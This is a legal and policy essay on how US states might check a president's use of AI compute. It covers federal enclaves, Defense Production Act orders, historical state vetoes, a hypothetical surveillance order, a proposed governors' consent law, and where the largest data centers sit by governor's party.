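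A federal enclave is land where the state has given up most of its authority. The Constitution gives Congress exclusive power to legislate for places that the federal government buys, with the consent of the state's legislature, for forts and other "needful buildings". State laws from before the transfer generally stay in force if they don't interfere with federal purposes, but later ones don't apply unless Congress allows them or the state reserved the power. If an Army base became an enclave in 1942, a state law on data centers passed in 2027 would normally not apply there. Many bases include both land under exclusive federal jurisdiction and land under ordinary state law, sometimes just across a road from each other.

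State legislatures once had a real check on the federal government, because it couldn't create an enclave without their consent. Most gave that consent generations ago. Legislatures could refuse it for new land, but the federal government can still buy or condemn the land and rely on intergovernmental immunity.

State utility commissions keep some say over how a data center on a military base gets its electricity, because Congress has barred federal agencies, with some exceptions, from spending appropriated money on electricity in ways that violate state utility law. An on-site gas or nuclear plant would reduce the commission's influence.

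None of the three largest US data centers is on federal land, so a president who wanted the most compute in 2026 would have to look beyond it. But a check that relies on host states also has to account for the next generation of sites, because a developer that finds local officials slow or hostile can now lease federal land and avoid dealing with most of them. The developer's landlord would then be the president, whom the check is meant to restrain.

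### How a president can direct or take compute

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives a president the easiest way to use a private cluster without owning it. Its priority power lets the government place a "rated order" that a company must accept and fill before its other customers' orders, if the order promotes national defense. The act covers services as well as goods, and defines national defense to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. A company normally has 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject a rated order, depending on the order's priority, but may have as little as six hours in an emergency. It can reject an order only for narrow reasons. Willful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison.

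The act also protects companies from liability for damages or penalties that result from obeying an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. If a state fined a data center for running a surveillance program under a rated order, the company would cite this protection and probably win.

Two administrations have already used the Defense Production Act, or threatened to use it, on AI developers. In 2023, President Biden used its information-gathering powers to require developers to report large training runs and computing clusters. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk instead. Congress must periodically renew the act's priority power, which gives it a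 regular chance to narrow that power.

The federal government gains more from owning a data center than from using someone else's. An agency with the money and authority can buy one from a willing seller, as DHS bought its warehouses. If the owner won't sell, the government can condemn the property. Under a 1931 law, it gets title as soon as it files a declaration in federal court and deposits its estimate of fair compensation. The judge then sets a date for the owner to hand over possession. The Supreme Court held in *Kohl v. United States* (1876) that the government doesn't need the state's consent to condemn property.

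Money is a bigger obstacle to federal seizure than state law is. Military departments can't acquire real estate without authorization from Congress, and a site like Colossus 2 costs tens of billions of dollars. The chips are movable equipment, so the statutes on condemning land may not cover them. An agency could save money by condemning a temporary lease on the building, but it would still need the chips.

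Seizing a site outright is riskier for a president. Congress let the Defense Production Act's original power to requisition property expire in 1953. The military draft law still lets the president take over a plant that refuses to fill a military order for "articles or materials", but a court would have to decide whether an AI model's output counts as either. The leading case on seizure without a statute is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later.

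Once the government owns a site, the president can also use the pollution exemptions for federal facilities. Private sites can get some relief too. Godar counts more than 100 Clean Air Act exemptions from President Trump, many of them for private plants under a provision on hazardous pollutants. A gas turbine exempted under that provision would still have to comply with the rest of its state air permit.

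### What a state can refuse to provide

States have a stronger legal position when they withhold their own resources. Under the anti-commandeering doctrine, the federal government can't order state officials to carry out a federal program. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *Printz v. United States* (1997), holding that Congress couldn't require local sheriffs to run background checks on gun buyers. Neither Congress nor the president can override the doctrine by showing that the federal interest is important.

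In February 2026, New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, barred state agencies from letting immigration officers enter nonpublic parts of state buildings or use state land as a staging area without a judicial warrant. The federal government sued, and on September 4 District Judge Castner (2026) dismissed the case, *United States of America v. The State of New Jersey*. The judge held that New Jersey was acting as the owner of its property, not as a regulator, and that declining to help federal officers isn't the same as obstructing them.

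Castner also rejected the discrimination claim. Only the federal government enforces civil immigration law, so New Jersey wasn't treating anyone else better. By the same reasoning, a state could probably keep military or foreign intelligence work off its own computers, since no state agency does that work.

Owning land doesn't always let a state or local government block federal use of it. King County, Washington, tried to stop private companies at an airport it owns from servicing ICE's charter flights. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the county in 2024, partly because the policy would have forced ICE to change its whole approach to deportation flights. A state that leased land to a private data center and banned federal customers in the lease would be in a position more like King County's than New Jersey's.

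The anti-commandeering doctrine protects too little compute to matter much on its own. A university cluster like New York's Empire AI is tiny by frontier standards. The doctrine also doesn't exempt states from laws that apply equally to private parties, so a state that rented out its chips commercially might have to fill a rated order like any other supplier. States could do more by withholding staff and records. If a state refused to hand over its driving, tax and benefit files, the AI in a surveillance program would have less to search. *Printz* left open whether Congress can require states simply to supply information, so the protection for records is less secure than the one for staff.

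### An order on March 1, 2027

Suppose the Defense Production Act's priority power is in force on March 1, 2027. That day, the Defense Department sends an emergency rated order to a company that owns a one-gigawatt cluster in a state whose governor opposes the president. The department wants 40% of the chips for six months to read the private messages of journalists and opposition organizers, but it describes the work as counterintelligence.

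The company has until that evening to answer. Its lawyers advise it to accept, and by Wednesday its engineers have moved other customers' jobs off the chips. The state has had no part in this. The order goes to the company, nobody has to tell the governor, and electricity use looks normal. On March 15, an employee tells the state's attorney general about the order, at some risk of prosecution because the program is classified.

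| Date | What the state does | How Washington responds | Likely delay to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 16 | Asks a federal judge to stop the program | Argues that the state has no right to sue and that the evidence is secret | Weeks or permanent if the judge agrees; otherwise none |
| March 17 | Orders the utility to disconnect the site | Issues an emergency order to restore power | Hours or days |
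| March 18 | Sues the company under a state surveillance law | Moves the case to federal court and cites the act's liability shield | Probably none |
| March 19 | Asks the county to revoke the building's permit | Waits for the hearing, then sues | None for months |
| March 22 | Sends state police to keep the breakers open | Gets a court order, then sends troops | Days or a few weeks |

The lawsuit is the state's best option. Maryland's experience suggests that a judge could act within a day and issue a longer injunction in about five weeks. But states generally can't sue the federal government just to protect their residents' rights, so the attorney general would need to show an injury to the state itself. Maryland could point to sewage in its rivers. Here, the attorney general would need something like evidence that the program was reading state officials' messages. If the employee brought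 such evidence and the judge acted on March 17, the program would have run for about two weeks of its planned six months. If the judge heard from both sides first, the program might run into late April.

One precedent for sending state police went badly for the governor. In September 1957, Arkansas's governor, Orval Faubus, used the National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a Little Rock high school, in defiance of federal court orders. President Eisenhower took command of the Guard and sent in the Army, and the students started regular classes three weeks after Faubus had first turned them away. The Constitution favored Eisenhower, and although it might favor the governor in a dispute over compute, federal soldiers would arrive before the Supreme Court ruled.

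The president could weaken the state's position by taking over the site. The federal government could buy it quickly if the company was willing to sell and Congress had provided the money. DHS, for example, closed on the Williamsport warehouse 23 days after the press revealed its plan. Once the government owned the site, state zoning wouldn't apply, and the president could exempt the site's generators from the state's air permit.

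The timetable changes most if the company refuses the order. The Justice Department, rather than the state, would then have to ask a judge for an injunction to enforce it, and the program couldn't start on those chips until the judge ruled. The state would learn of the program before it began instead of two weeks later. It could join the case on the company's side and tell the court about any state law the order would make the company break.

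## State vetoes that Congress created, and how they fared

In the emergency order example, the state learned of the surveillance program two weeks late because no federal law required the Defense Department to ask the governor first. Congress could pass a law that makes a state's approval a condition of federal action. Preemption and intergovernmental immunity would then no longer be obstacles, because the state would be using a power that federal law gave it. Congress has put such conditions into laws on the National Guard, nuclear waste, offshore ports and water pollution, and states have refused approval under all four.

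| Law | What needs a state's approval | Deadline for the state | Who can override a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed Forces Reserve Act of 1952 | Peacetime training of the state's National Guard by the federal government | None | Nobody, until Congress rewrote the rule in 1986 |
| Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 | The site of a permanent nuclear waste repository | 60 days after the president recommends the site | A majority of both chambers of Congress |
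| Deepwater Port Act of 1974 | A federal license for an offshore oil or gas port | 45 days after the last public hearing | Nobody |
| Clean Water Act of 1972, section 401 | Federal permits for projects that may discharge into rivers, lakes or wetlands | One year at most | Nobody directly, but a federal agency can find that the state missed its deadline |

### Governors and the National Guard

Since 1933, people who join a state's National Guard have also joined a federal reserve force. Until 1952, the federal government could order Guard units to active duty only in a national emergency. A 1952 act let it order them to train at other times, but only with their governor's consent. The act didn't specify acceptable reasons for refusing, so a governor could refuse for any reason. The president could still call up the Guard in a war or national emergency without the governor's consent.

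For 33 years, governors seem to have consented routinely. In 1985, California's governor refused to let 450 Guard members train in Honduras, which borders three countries then fighting civil wars. Maine's governor soon refused a similar mission. Congress responded in 1986 with the Montgomery Amendment, a section of the annual defense bill. It barred governors from refusing duty abroad over objections to its "location, purpose, type, or schedule".

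Minnesota's governor, Rudy Perpich, sued after the amendment kept him from blocking a training mission to Central America in January 1987, pointing out that the Constitution leaves militia training to the states. In *Perpich v. Department of Defense* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Minnesota. The justices reasoned that Guard members on federal duty temporarily belong to the Army, not the state militia, so the Constitution had never required the governors' veto and Congress could take it back. The attorneys general of 23 states sided with the Defense Department, and only five sided with Minnesota.

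Governors kept a small part of the veto. Both sides in the case agreed that a governor could still refuse a mission that would leave the state unable to handle a local emergency. Perpich thought this was worth very little, since at most several hundred of Minnesota's 13,000 Guard members would be away at once. The federal government's lawyers argued that states could have the Guard for their own needs but couldn't use it to thwart national security policies they disliked. A president could similarly argue that a governor may save electricity for hospitals during a blackout but may not object to how the chips are used.

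The wording of a consent rule also matters. A separate statute requires the president to issue certain orders calling up the Guard "through the governors." In June 2025, President Trump took control of California's Guard over Governor Newsom's objection, and the Ninth Circuit held that those words gave the governor no veto.

### Nevada and Yucca Mountain

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act let the host state veto the president's recommended site for the country's nuclear waste, but gave Congress a quick way to override the veto. The state's governor or legislature could send Congress a notice of disapproval, which blocked the site unless both chambers approved it within 90 days of continuous session. Special rules for the vote prevented a minority of senators from blocking it with a filibuster.

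President George W. Bush chose Yucca Mountain, Nevada, on February 15, 2002, after what the energy secretary described as 12 years and $6.8 billion of study, according to PBS (2002). Nevada's governor, Kenny Guinn, vetoed the choice on April 8. In the accompanying *Statement of Reasons* (Guinn, 2002), he argued that science, law and respect for the states all weighed against the site. A House committee approved the override 41 to 6, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), and the full House followed 306 to 117 on May 8. The Senate agreed on July 9, and Bush signed the resolution, *Public Law 107–200* (2002), on July 23, 106 days after the veto.

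Yet the repository never opened. Nevada's state engineer denied the project permanent water rights. When the Energy Department applied for a construction license in 2008, Nevada filed more than 200 objections. By then a Nevada senator, Harry Reid, was Senate majority leader, and Barack Obama had promised while campaigning for president to stop the project. In 2010 the Obama administration tried to withdraw the license application, and Congress soon stopped funding the work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff finished their safety review in 2015. They found that the design met most requirements but recommended against authorizing construction, partly because the Energy Department still lacked the land and water rights. In 2017 the Trump administration asked for money to restart licensing, and Congress refused.

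Nevada got what it wanted, but mostly by means other than its veto. The repository needed a federal license, state water and a new appropriation every year, and each gave its opponents another chance to stop it. A private data center that is already running needs no annual appropriation and no federal license, so a state that lost the vote in Congress would have far fewer other ways to resist than Nevada did.

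### Governors and offshore ports

The strongest of the four vetoes covers ports that companies build in federal waters to load or unload oil and gas. Under the current text of the Deepwater Port Act (*Title 33—Navigation and Navigable Waters*, U.S. Code), federal officials can't license a port without the approval of the governor of every adjacent coastal state. A state counts as adjacent if a pipeline would connect it directly to the port or if it lies within 15 miles of the port. Other states can only comment. If a governor does nothing for 45 days after the last hearing, that counts as approval. A governor can refuse without meeting any legal standard, and the act's section on governors provides no way to override the refusal.

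The Maritime Administration's *Withdrawn, Cancelled, and Disapproved Applications*, a federal list that runs to 2020, includes four projects that governors refused:

| Project | Governor's refusal | Main objection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Pass Energy Hub, Louisiana | May 5, 2006 | Harm to marine life | Company changed the design and won approval, then couldn't finance the port |
| Cabrillo Port, California | May 18, 2007 | Air pollution and harm to marine life | Federal government denied the license 18 days later |
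| Liberty Natural Gas, New Jersey | February 8, 2011 | Not given in the list | Company amended its application, then withdrew it in March 2012 |
| Port Ambrose, New York | November 12, 2015 | Security, the economy and a possible renewable energy project | Company withdrew six days later |

Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, used the veto to bargain. A company planned to warm its liquefied gas with seawater, which could kill fish eggs and larvae. MarineLink reported that Blanco vetoed the plan two days before the deadline and promised to support only terminals with "a closed loop system", which doesn't draw in seawater continuously. Less than four weeks later, the company proposed a closed-loop system.

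New York's refusal is more relevant to compute because the reasons for it went well beyond pollution. Governor Andrew Cuomo cited the state's security and economy, and no federal official had the power to reject those reasons. But the veto applies only to the license. After a port opens, federal officials decide whether to seek its suspension or closure, so even this law gives a governor no control over the port's later use.

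Congress has left the veto mostly unchanged for half a century, though in 2023 it removed a provision that let a more distant state claim the same power if an oil spill or other damage threatened its coast just as much.

### Water-quality certificates

Section 401 of the Clean Water Act gives states a veto over many more projects, but on narrower grounds. A company that needs a federal permit for work that may pollute a river, lake or wetland must first ask the state to certify that the work will meet the state's water-quality rules. The state must answer within a reasonable time, and never more than a year, according to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel's *New EPA Clean Water Act Rule Attempts to Streamline Permitting Process*. If the state refuses, the federal agency can't issue the permit, but if it misses the deadline, it loses its veto.

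States and Native American tribes approve 95% of the permits that the Army Corps of Engineers issues, according to New York Times reporting cited in Oil & Gas Watch's *Trump Administration limits states' authority to block pipeline construction* (2026). But a few refusals stopped large projects. In 2016, New York refused to certify the Constitution Pipeline, which would have carried gas from Pennsylvania. In 2017, Washington state rejected a coal export terminal, partly because of train traffic and air pollution.

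Federal officials then found ways to weaken the veto without going back to Congress. New York had asked the pipeline company to withdraw and resubmit its request, which restarted the one-year review period. According to the *Regulatory Tracker* of Harvard's environmental and energy law program, FERC, the federal energy regulator, decided in August 2019 that New York had therefore missed its deadline and waived its power, and reaffirmed that finding in December. By then, New York's refusal had held for more than three years. The company gave up on the pipeline two months later, though it has since tried to revive it.

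In June 2020, the EPA barred states from considering effects unrelated to water quality, such as air pollution. The Biden administration replaced that rule in 2023 with one that let states consider the whole project's effects on water. On December 2, 2026, the EPA narrowed the veto again. Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said some states had "weaponized this process" to block projects for reasons unrelated to water. Under the new rule (EPA, 2026), a state may consider only whether a discharge covered by a federal permit will meet the state's water-quality requirements. It can't ask a company to withdraw and resubmit its request, and it can't change a certificate after granting it unless the company agrees. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication, according to Headwaters Wire's *EPA finalizes rule limiting state Clean Water Act 401 reviews* (2026).

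The agency's ban on changing a certificate without the company's agreement would matter most to a state that hoped to use this veto to keep control over a data center, because the state could not later withdraw its consent. The rule also exempts the Army Corps's nationwide permits, which approve whole categories of construction in advance, so a data center that fits one might not need the state's certificate. Opponents will probably sue, and they may have a better chance than they would have had a few years ago, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

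Congress's own limits became law a day later, on December 3, when President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a permitting law that had passed the Senate 62 to 33 and the House 249 to 176, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). Challengers now have 150 days to sue over a federal environmental review, and a court that finds the review flawed can only send it back to the agency. States probably can no longer halt a project the way Maryland halted the detention center in Williamsport.

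The new US permitting law does little to weaken state control over ordinary data centers. *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026) reports that the law makes it harder for states to challenge projects over water quality and to delay some interstate transmission lines, but leaves in place state and local permits for projects on private land.

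### California's nuclear moratorium

California blocked new nuclear plants even though Congress had not given it a veto. In 1976 its legislature banned them until the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste. Two utilities sued, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act left nuclear safety to the federal government.

In *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1983), the Supreme Court agreed with the utilities that states could not regulate nuclear safety, but it upheld the ban. Congress had preserved the states' power to regulate nuclear plants for purposes other than protection against radiation, and California claimed an economic purpose. If a plant had nowhere to send its waste, its storage pools could fill up and force it to shut down, leaving customers to pay for a plant that produced no electricity. The justices accepted this explanation and declined to investigate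 individual legislators' motives.

A similar argument failed in Vermont, which tried to control a plant that was already running. In 2006, Vermont's legislature required the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant to get its approval to operate past March 2012. The state senate voted against letting the plant continue, and federal regulators later renewed its license. The owner sued, and in 2013 a federal appeals court ruled in its favor, holding that the legislature had acted out of concern about radiation despite the economic reasons it gave. The record showed legislators looking for other words to use in place of "safety". The owner closed the plant the next year anyway because it was losing money.

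Courts still disagree about how far to question a state's stated purpose. In a 2019 case about Virginia's ban on uranium mining, three Supreme Court justices argued that judges should avoid examining legislators' motives at all.

No federal statute yet reserves AI safety to the federal government as the Atomic Energy Act reserves radiation safety. A state can therefore openly regulate frontier AI for safety reasons, as California does. If Congress later set up a federal licensing system for frontier models, safety would become the worst reason a state could give for stopping compute, and its best reasons would be electricity costs, grid reliability and land use.

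Those economic reasons would help a state block a new data center, but not a particular use of an existing one. A surveillance program draws the same power as a chatbot, so a state that cut off only the surveillance program couldn't plausibly claim to be protecting electricity customers. Privacy would be a better basis for such a law, because it is the state's real concern and a federal law on catastrophic AI risks might not displace it. States could improve their chances by asking Congress to include a clause, like the one that saved California's moratorium, that preserves their power to regulate AI for purposes other than preventing catastrophes.

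### What a statutory key over compute might look like

Congress could go further and require state consent for some federal uses of AI. The design below is inferred from how the older vetoes worked, not taken from an existing bill.

The law would have to define the uses that need consent by their purpose, not by the amount of compute. Suppose an agency wants to read the messages of 30 million people who each write 50 messages a day, and each message is about 100 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). That comes to 150 billion tokens a day. One H100 chip running a mid-sized model can process roughly 5,000 tokens a second, or about 430 million a day, so about 350 chips could do the job. A more thorough program that used a hundred times as much compute per message would need 35,000 chips, or about 3% of Colossus 2. A rule that applied only to jobs above 10 megawatts would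 not cover the smaller program.

The veto should probably cover only uses directed at people inside the United States, such as searching private communications without individual warrants or choosing people to arrest. Congress took away the National Guard veto when governors used it to resist foreign policy, but it has been more patient with governors who were protecting their own coasts. Excluding foreign intelligence and military operations abroad would make the law weaker but much easier to defend.

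A veto held only by the host state would be nearly useless against a program that needs 350 chips, because the agency could move the program to a friendlier state or onto a military base. Congress could instead require approval from a panel of governors, wherever the program ran. In a simple model, the panel has two governors from each party. The two from the president's party always approve, while each of the other two has a 70% chance of refusing an abusive program and a 20% chance of wrongly refusing a legitimate one.

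If three approvals are enough, the panel stops an abuse only when both governors from the other party refuse, which has a 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% chance of happening. It blocks a legitimate program 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If all four must approve, the panel stops 91% of abuses but also blocks 36% of legitimate programs. The three-vote rule seems better, since the president would have to persuade at least one governor from the other party, and a single stubborn governor couldn't stop useful work.

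Federal law treats a coastal governor's silence on a proposed port as approval. That rule makes sense for a port, but for domestic surveillance it would reward an agency for overwhelming or confusing the governors, so silence on surveillance should count as refusal except in emergencies. The emergency exception could follow the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the attorney general start urgent surveillance but requires a court's approval within seven days. Consent should also expire, perhaps after 90 days, because a surveillance program can change its targets overnight. The three laws on building projects give states little or no power to withdraw approval later.

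Governors can't make a sensible decision about a program they aren't allowed to know about. A 2010 executive order lets federal agencies share classified information with governors without the usual background investigation, but it doesn't require them to share anything, and a president can revoke it. The statute would have to give each governor, and at least one technical adviser, a right to see the program's legal justification, its targets and records of the computing jobs. It could also cancel any consent that an agency obtained by misdescribing the program, as the Defense Department did in the earlier example when it called its program counterintelligence.

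If the president could override a state's refusal, the veto would be pointless. The law could let a court set aside a refusal with no plausible reason behind it, but only Congress should be able to overrule a reasonable one. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act made it easy for Congress to override a state's veto by exempting the vote from the filibuster. Without that exemption, the Senate minority could usually block an override.

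The law would also need to bind the companies that run the chips. Soldiers had to travel to Honduras, so a governor would notice if they left without permission, but a computing job can start without anyone outside the building knowing. Congress could make it a crime for a company to run a covered job without a certificate of consent, and amend the Defense Production Act so that its protection from liability didn't apply. The company's engineers could then cite a federal law when they refused to run such a job.

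A president would argue that Congress can't hand part of the executive's job to state officials. Two federal appeals courts rejected that argument when they upheld a law that requires the interior secretary to get a governor's agreement before allowing a tribe to open a casino on some newly acquired land. Intelligence work is more sensitive, so judges might be less willing to accept a governors' veto over it, especially if the president claimed that the veto interfered with the commander in chief's powers.

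### Why Congress might take it back

The history of the National Guard veto is the best reason to doubt that a state veto could check national control of AI compute. Congress removed most of the governors' power the year after they first refused, in a military bill it had to pass anyway. A veto over the president's use of AI would matter far more to the federal government than a training trip for 450 soldiers.

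The survival of the offshore port veto is only modest evidence that state vetoes last. A company that loses one port can often build another elsewhere, so a refusal matters little to the federal government. Yucca Mountain mattered more, and Congress overrode Nevada within four months. Congress can act even faster when its members agree. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes how a federal law overrode Vermont's labeling requirement for genetically modified food less than a month after the requirement took effect.

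A state veto would also be hard to enact, since a president would probably refuse to sign the bill. The most likely time to pass one is just after a scandal. Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978, for example, after investigators revealed that the government had spied on civil rights leaders and antiwar activists.

Repeal would take time, so a refusal could still stop an urgent program. Governors would have good reason to save the power for serious cases, since they might get to use it only once.

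## Whether host states would refuse

Before the November 2026 elections, about five-sixths of the capacity at the largest US AI data centers was in states with Republican governors. From January 2027, well over half of it will be in states with Democratic governors. Governors are usually quicker to resist a president of the other party, so host states will have more reason to use whatever powers they hold. But an opposition governor may still want the tax revenue from a data center, and may never find out what its chips are being used for.

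### Where the largest sites are

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis had grown to 1,246 megawatts of computing hardware by late November. The next largest sites were New Carlisle in Indiana and Stargate in Abilene, Texas, followed by Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, at 676 megawatts, and Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta, at 636. All five states had Republican governors in 2026. Democrats will take over as governor in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which have 48% of the five sites' capacity.

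The table below adds 23 smaller sites from *Map & projects*, a website that republishes Epoch AI's estimates from June. Some of those sites have probably grown since, so the shares are approximate.

| Governor's party | States, with megawatts at 28 of the largest sites | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican before and after January 2027 | Tennessee 1,586; Indiana 1,215; Nebraska 536; Mississippi 512; Idaho 152 | 4,001 | 42% |
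| Republican, then Democratic | Ohio 1,455; Texas 1,210; Georgia 636; Iowa 427; Nevada 161 | 3,889 | 41% |
| Democratic before and after | Virginia 658; Wisconsin 369; Arizona 292; Oregon 154; New York 100 | 1,573 | 17% |

Democrats held 24 governorships before the elections (Gooding, *Map shows Democratic governors' dramatic surge amid GOP wipeout*, 2026) and will hold 30 after a late win in Alaska (PBS News, *Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins becomes first Democrat since 1998 elected governor in Alaska*, 2026).

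The states that still have Republican governors have about 4 gigawatts of AI compute between them. A president who could get those chips from their current users could run any operation that needed less than that without a Democratic governor's help. The elections matter more for very large operations. One that needed 6 gigawatts could have run entirely in Republican-led states in 2026, when those states had nearly 8, but from January it would need at least one state with a Democratic governor.

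New construction will change these shares again. Epoch AI expects the five largest sites of 2028 to be in Wisconsin, Indiana, New Mexico, Louisiana and Tennessee. Wisconsin and New Mexico, which will both have Democratic governors in 2027, account for 44% of the planned capacity at those five sites. Louisiana elects a governor in 2027 and Indiana in 2028. If a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, the states now most likely to refuse will become the president's allies.

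### What the new governors will control

A governor's party is only a rough guide to what a state would do, because other officials hold many of the state's powers. In Texas, Democrats won the governorship, but Republicans kept the state Senate, Gooding reports. A new law on how data centers may be used would therefore need Republican votes. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa also can't quickly replace the commission that regulates electricity, because its members serve staggered six-year terms and new ones need the Senate's approval.

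Georgia's voters elect their utility regulators directly, and Democrats will have a 3–2 majority on the commission (Pantazi, 2026, *In 5 states, Republicans may lose every statewide executive race*). Texas and Georgia also elected Democratic attorneys general, Nathan Johnson and Tanya Miller, who can sue the federal government without asking the legislature. The new attorneys general may be the most important change for a state trying to stop an abuse, because a lawsuit is usually its best option against a federal program that is already running.

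Legislatures sometimes weaken new officials before they take office. In December 2018, Wisconsin's Republican legislature limited the powers of the incoming Democratic governor and attorney general. A legislature that expected a governor to obstruct the president could likewise limit the state's emergency powers over electricity.

### Tax breaks and campaign money

Thirty-eight states offer tax breaks to data centers, usually by exempting servers and other equipment from sales tax. The chips at a large site cost billions of dollars and need replacing every few years, so the exemption can save the operator a lot of money.

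Virginia's tax break shows how competition between states can spread these exemptions. The state introduced it in 2008 for counties with high unemployment, then extended it to every county in 2010 after losing an Apple project to North Carolina, according to *Which States Will Win the AI Race?*, an essay that favors faster construction. Data centers now provide half of Loudoun County's tax revenue. If they left, the county would have to replace that revenue or cut spending on schools and services.

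Mississippi goes further and puts together incentive packages for individual projects. Musk praised the state's "insane execution speed", according to the essay, and Amazon has committed $25 billion to data centers there. At a National Governors Association meeting, E&E News found governors of both parties competing for data center sites. PBS News reports that President Trump has said he "would absolutely want" a big data center if he were a governor offered one.

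A state that depends on this money could still refuse. An owner that has spent $30 billion on a site can't easily leave if the state blocks one customer's surveillance program, and the state collects the same taxes whatever the chips compute. The greater risk is to future investment. The owner could install its next generation of chips in another state, and other developers might decide that the state is unpredictable. A governor would weigh those losses against an abuse that might mostly affect people elsewhere.

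Developers can also influence officials directly. Texas Governor Greg Abbott raised $9 million from donors with ties to data centers, including about $4.9 million from people and companies that develop, own or operate them, according to The Texas Tribune. The donations evidently didn't stop him from calling for regulation of the industry at the time, and he still lost to Hinojosa. Wu argues in *Techno-Federalism* that technology companies in effect regulate AI alongside governments, partly by exploiting local protectionism and differences between jurisdictions. xAI's choice of Mississippi for its turbines may be an example.

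### Why voters object

Public opinion has been moving against data centers, including in places that support the president. *Texas Republicans have a data center problem* (Banner Press, 2026) cites a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 65% of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their community. It also reports that nearly 60% of the data centers planned or under construction in Texas were in state House districts that voted for Trump and elected a Republican representative.

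In April, voters in Festus, Missouri, removed half the city council for supporting a $6 billion data center, even though labor unions and the state's Republican governor had backed it. PBS News reports that some governors who once courted the industry have halted their states' sales-tax exemptions. Virginia has considered repealing the exemption that helped build its data center industry. At the governors' meeting, Kentucky's Democratic governor, Andy Beshear, said families couldn't afford more rate increases, and Indiana's Republican governor, Mike Braun, shared the concern.

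But opponents of data centers complain mainly about power bills, water, noise, land use, tax breaks and distrust of the companies and their owners, according to Grist. A council member elected on a promise to block a data center hasn't committed to challenging the Pentagon. A company could also satisfy many of these critics by paying for its own power plant, which would give the state less control over the company's electricity.

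A governor whose voters already resent a data center would lose little support by shutting it down for a week, and might gain some. This makes it easier for the governor to refuse an abusive president, but also to shut the site down for a bad reason.

### What state officials can find out

No government keeps a database of US data centers, according to Cleanview's *Data centers in the United States* (2026). Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, built its own from air permits, building permits, rezoning requests and utility filings. These records show where a site is, when it will open and how much power it needs, but not who rents the chips.

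A utility can measure a site's electricity use from minute to minute, which reveals a little more. A long training run can make demand jump and fall as thousands of chips start and stop together, while demand from a chatbot tends to follow its users' daily schedule. Batteries at the site can smooth out both patterns. A surveillance program can also use far too little power to notice. At Colossus 2's power use per unit of computing, a program running on the equivalent of 350 H100 chips would draw about 0.3 megawatts, or 0.02% of the site's capacity. Even the equivalent of 35,000 chips would draw only about 30 megawatts, and that demand could just as easily come from a new commercial customer.

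State officials can demand other records, but what they can get and how fast they can act depend on the office:

| Official | What they can learn | What they would probably miss | How fast they can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility commission | Electricity use, backup power and terms of service | Who uses the chips | Usually months |
| Environmental regulator | Generators, fuel, emissions and water discharges | Everything about the computing | Days for an inspection; months to revoke a permit |
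| Attorney general | Leases, customer lists and contracts, by subpoena | Classified records | A day to seek a court order; weeks to get documents |
| Governor | What state agencies know, and whatever federal officials share | Programs the president keeps secret | Hours for an emergency order |

The governor can act fastest but would have little to act on without a tip. The attorney general has the best investigative tools, but a company can ask a judge to narrow a subpoena, and the Justice Department can step in to protect secret records. Even a complete customer list might show only that a defense contractor rents 5% of the site.

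Some state employees have security clearances, including the generals who command each state's National Guard and many of the police who share intelligence with federal agents at "fusion centers" in every state. But the federal government grants these clearances and can withdraw them, and holding one doesn't let an officer share secrets with the state's attorney general.

Technical skill would be easier to acquire, since a state could hire a few engineers who understand computing clusters. But those engineers would still need a law that let them inspect records. States can also be secretive about data centers. The Texas Tribune reports that a Texas state agency sued to stop the release of data-center records that it thought could help terrorists.

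A host state would therefore most likely learn of an abuse from someone inside the company or the government, and its willingness to refuse would matter only after that person had taken the risk of reporting it.

### Lawsuits against the administration

States have readily fought the Trump administration in court. The Progressive State Leaders Committee, a group that supports Democratic attorneys general, counts 136 cases filed against it by state attorneys general as of early September 2026, or about seven a month since January 2025. By the Committee's count, the states had won 71 of the 87 cases in which a court had ruled, or 82%.

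*Milestone Crossed* (Goodman, 2026), in the legal publication Just Security, reports that plaintiffs of all kinds had filed more than 1,000 suits against the administration's policies by mid-November. They obtained relief, including temporary orders, in 66% of the cases with a ruling, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Policy Lawsuits Top 1,000 as Courts Block Actions in Many Cases* (2026). Although the two groups may count wins differently, and attorneys general can pick strong cases and friendly courts, states evidently sue and win often.

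Much of this litigation concerns abuses like those a check on AI would be meant to prevent. In August, several attorneys general sued the Postal Service over a rule that would let it mail ballots only to voters on a new national list. In October, California sued to stop immigration officers from making arrests in state courthouses, according to the Progressive State Leaders Committee's *Ongoing court cases and litigation*.

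A state that wins in court may protect only itself. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably can't block a policy nationwide when a narrower order would fully protect the people who sued. If New York won an order against a surveillance program in Tennessee, the program might have to stop reading New York's records but could keep reading everyone else's.

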